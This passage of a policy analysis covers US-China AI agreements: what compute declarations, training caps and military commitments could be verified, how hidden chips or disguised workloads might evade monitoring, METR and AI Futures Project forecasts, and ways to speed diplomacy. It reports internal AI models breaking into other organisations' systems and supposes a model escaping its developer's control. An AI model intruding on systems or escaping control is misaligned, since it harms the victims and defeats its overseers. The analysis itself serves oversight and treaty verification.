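Declarations of computing power make the same problem more serious, because they reveal capability and are also a basis for limits. A declaration that showed a wide American lead might let American laboratories be more careful, but it could also alarm China. One that showed the two countries almost level could make the race more dangerous, at least until they agreed on a limit. Those who favor parity, as Plan A does, therefore have good reason to want declarations and limits close together in time.

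### What each side could check today

Some commitments are useful even if nobody can check them, but a government that gives up something valuable will want to know whether its rival has done the same. The table shows roughly what the United States and China could find out about each other now.

| Commitment | What a government would need to know | What it can find out today |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Whether the other side reports its serious accidents | Accidents that reach its own networks or the press |
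| Advance notification | Whether notice came before the step | The date of a public release, but seldom the start of training or internal use |
| Shared testing methods | Whether laboratories run the tests and report them honestly | The abilities of models it can obtain |
| Declared computing power | Whether the declaration is complete | The location of many large data centres and the owners of most chips |
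| Limits on training | What declared chips are doing, and whether others are hidden | Some evidence from informants and intelligence agencies |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Who decided, and with how much thought | Published rules, but very little about practice |

Claims about test results are easier to check for Chinese models than for American ones. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so American and British officials can download a model and test it themselves, as they did with Kimi K3. Chinese officials cannot do the same with the best American models, which are closed. If Beijing required its own strongest models to be closed, Washington would need China's cooperation to repeat a test. Results also go out of date because, as Singer points out, developers update models after release and users discover new abilities in them.

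Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work of monitoring computing power into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that monitored chips are not used for anything forbidden. They think governments could track new chips because so few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML builds all the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. However, Chinese-made accelerators already have a large share of China's market, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

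Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it. The large data centres Epoch AI has identified from public sources hold only about 15 percent of the chips, although it was not trying to find smaller ones.

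Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Whether that is good enough depends on how much computation the two governments allow for a training run. If each chip performs about 400 trillion calculations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 of them could reach the training cap that Scher and colleagues propose in about three days. The same site would need about eight years for a training run a thousand times larger, which is closer to what frontier developers do now.

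Satellites could do much to police a limit near today's frontier but little to police a much lower one. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. As violations require less computing power, Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden chips to fail before other forms of enforcement do. Delay makes verification harder, which is a reason to move quickly even if dangerous AI is further off than the boldest forecasts suggest.

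The remaining task is to check what known chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely separate ways of doing this, which they call layers:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
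- ordinary intelligence gathering

The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government, since a few loyal engineers might keep a secret for years. A cheating government could probably get around the chip features and outside devices until researchers make substantial progress on them. Baker and colleagues also study only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which excludes many smaller ones.

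Research since then has made parts of the technology more concrete:

- *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assesses secure areas inside AI chips, which could prove what a chip was running without revealing the model. It concludes that they still need research and development before governments could rely on them.
- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a device that would record the data going into and out of a group of AI chips, for both sides to check later.
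- *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current going into one H200 chip. The measurements cover training, everyday use of a model and other work, with some of the training hidden inside declared everyday use.

One chip is a long way from a data centre with 100,000, where an operator would have every reason to disguise the signal.

Even with perfect monitoring, governments would still have to decide which rule to enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training computation as a stand-in for safety, because AI safety is too poorly understood to support a better rule. Two governments could keep such a limit while their laboratories made AI more dangerous in other ways. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to verify limits on the research itself,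 and warns that work on verification could also help people evade it.

Governments could turn the chips off, a crude method that needs much less new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort when monitoring leaves doubt, since inspectors can confirm that a building has no power far more easily than what a running chip is calculating. The chips also serve paying customers, so a total shutdown would be extremely expensive. A government in a hurry might have to choose between a blunt rule that it can check soon and a precise one that needs years of research.

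### Why military promises are especially hard to check

The Shenzhen understanding, if China confirms it, would require humans to be involved in major military decisions. None of the methods above would do much to verify it, because the software that picks a target may run on a single chip inside a drone, whereas training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre.

An inspector could learn little from examining a drone about whether it needs an officer's approval to fire. A drone that needs approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and engineers could remove the approval step with a software update the day after the inspection. Missile silos were far easier to verify because nobody could build one overnight.

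The inspector would also need to know whether the officer understood the machine's recommendation and had time to reject it. A recording might show only that the officer pressed a button before an attack. Neither military would willingly show a rival its records of real operations, and either could alter them first.

Commanders have their own reasons to keep humans in control of their weapons, so both sides may keep a promise to do so most of the time, even without verification. The temptation to break it would be strongest in a fast-moving battle, when waiting for a human could mean losing. The two militaries could demonstrate their approval procedures at exercises, or keep records that would reveal any later changes and agree to share the relevant part after an accident. These measures could dispel some fears, but they would not prove that an officer was in charge during a war.

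### How fast AI and diplomacy are moving

Nearly nine years passed between the 1963 test ban and SALT I. Nuclear weapons changed a great deal in that time, but a bomb from 1963 was still formidable in 1972. An AI model can fall well behind the frontier within a year.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest measure of the pace of AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The table applies that rate to some intervals in US-China diplomacy. AI progress was slower during the older intervals, so the last column shows what a similar delay would mean today.

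| Diplomatic interval | Length | Growth in time horizons at today's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing summit to the first session of the AI dialogue, 2026 | 18 weeks | About 2 times |
| Beijing summit to the Shenzhen meeting, 2026 | 6 months | About 3 times |
| Break in defence policy talks after Pelosi's Taiwan visit | 17 months | About 26 times |
| Geneva session to the New York session, 2024–2026 | 28 months | More than 200 times |

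The US and Chinese presidents met three times in the six months from Beijing to Shenzhen. Those meetings produced a dialogue, a channel without published rules, and a military understanding that only one side has described. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

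The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were less certain, since one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

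What the trend means for everyday work is less clear. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on such benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections had implied. Real work often has unclear goals and no answer key, so METR's findings about its tasks and Naam's about office work could both be right.

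Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give the AI Futures Project's much more urgent forecast. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the best in the world but have no AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

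Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues extended several trends using simple methods and predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their fuller model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

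The forecast depends heavily on an estimate for one company that has a wide range, and much of the evidence behind it is secret. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model gave less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November. The forecast changed quickly and could change back. But AI progress had been faster than the forecasters expected, which is a poor reason for governments to assume they have plenty of time.

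If the forecast is right, the two governments may have about a year to reach verified limits before AI begins to improve AI with little human help. That is only about twice the time between the Beijing summit and the Shenzhen meeting. If Naam is right, they may have several years. Early work on verification would be useful in either case, and it would cost little compared with what the companies spend on data centres.

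### Whether talks could catch up

Defenders of a gradual approach can reply that diplomacy can speed up. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a great threat can bring quick cooperation, even between rivals. Seventeen days after the 2001 attacks, the United Nations Security Council required every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism.

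That example is encouraging for an agreement against terrorists who use AI, but less so for a limit on AI training, because the Security Council's permanent members were not giving up a capability of their own.

The accidents of July 2026 were a small test of the theory. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had broken into other organisations' systems, and both paused some training before largely restarting it. The Center for American Progress thinks the shock made leaders in Washington and Beijing more willing to talk. It also cites a Reuters report that the American side suggested asking laboratories to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. By late September the two governments had agreed on an incident channel. The accidents may have helped produce it, but they did not lead either government to propose a mutual limit.

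Waiting for a worse accident is a dangerous plan. The accident would have to frighten both governments without doing irreversible harm, and come before one side felt too close to victory to stop. Leaders might also blame each other for it.

Domestic policy has moved faster than diplomacy. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration took a few months to build a secret system that in effect licenses frontier models, despite its dislike of regulation. Its June order against Anthropic's models also showed that a government can act quickly when it controls the companies concerned and doesn't need another country's agreement. This speed favours parallel action, but only for restrictions that a country is willing to adopt alone.

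Engineers can also develop a monitoring device and test it against attacks before any president has endorsed a limit. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects with companies and government testers, along with exercises in which experts try to defeat the equipment. A trial could use ordinary chips and an unimportant model, so neither side would have to expose a valuable secret.

A draft treaty was ready before the 1963 talks, which supports this reply. But negotiators failed to agree on inspections despite years of technical study, which shows that preparation has limits. A working device would let leaders check compliance with a training cap, but they would still have to want a cap.

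### What a faster sequence would need

The US and China could start work on several commitments at once. They don't need to finish the rules for the incident channel before counting chips. While officials decide what counts as an incident, engineers could test monitoring devices and other specialists could compare tests for biological risks. If one group got stuck, the others could continue.

These groups would need technical skill and authority. The Asia Society analysis warns that, without agencies able to evaluate models and carry out decisions, an endorsement by two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". Each government could authorize one office to run joint trials and commit staff without waiting for the next summit.

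The governments could also agree in advance on how to respond to a serious accident. For example, they might agree that if a model escaped its developer's control and damaged systems in another country, senior officials would meet within three days and the developer would suspend related training until the officials had reviewed the cause. This rule would demand far less than a permanent cap, and leaders would not have to devise it during an emergency. The governments would still need to define escape and find a way to confirm the suspension.

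Chinese state television has added the condition that any American rules must apply equally to American companies, with outside audits. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has already met most of this condition because it has restricted American models more tightly than Chinese ones. Illinois will also require independent audits of frontier models, but only from January 2028, and the AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers before then. The federal licensing rules remain secret, so Chinese officials cannot easily confirm what they require. Washington could respond quickly by publishing at least an outline of them.

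A slowdown would also require better security. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model itself. American leaders would probably not agree to pause while a rival might be copying their best work. Stronger protection against theft would make pausing less risky for them, and both countries would want to keep such a system away from criminals.

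Finally, the meetings would have to be closer together. When the two presidents meet in Miami in December, they could name the officials in charge and schedule technical sessions every few weeks. At the rate of progress METR currently measures, models would be able to handle tasks more than twice as long if negotiators waited another 18 weeks for the next session.
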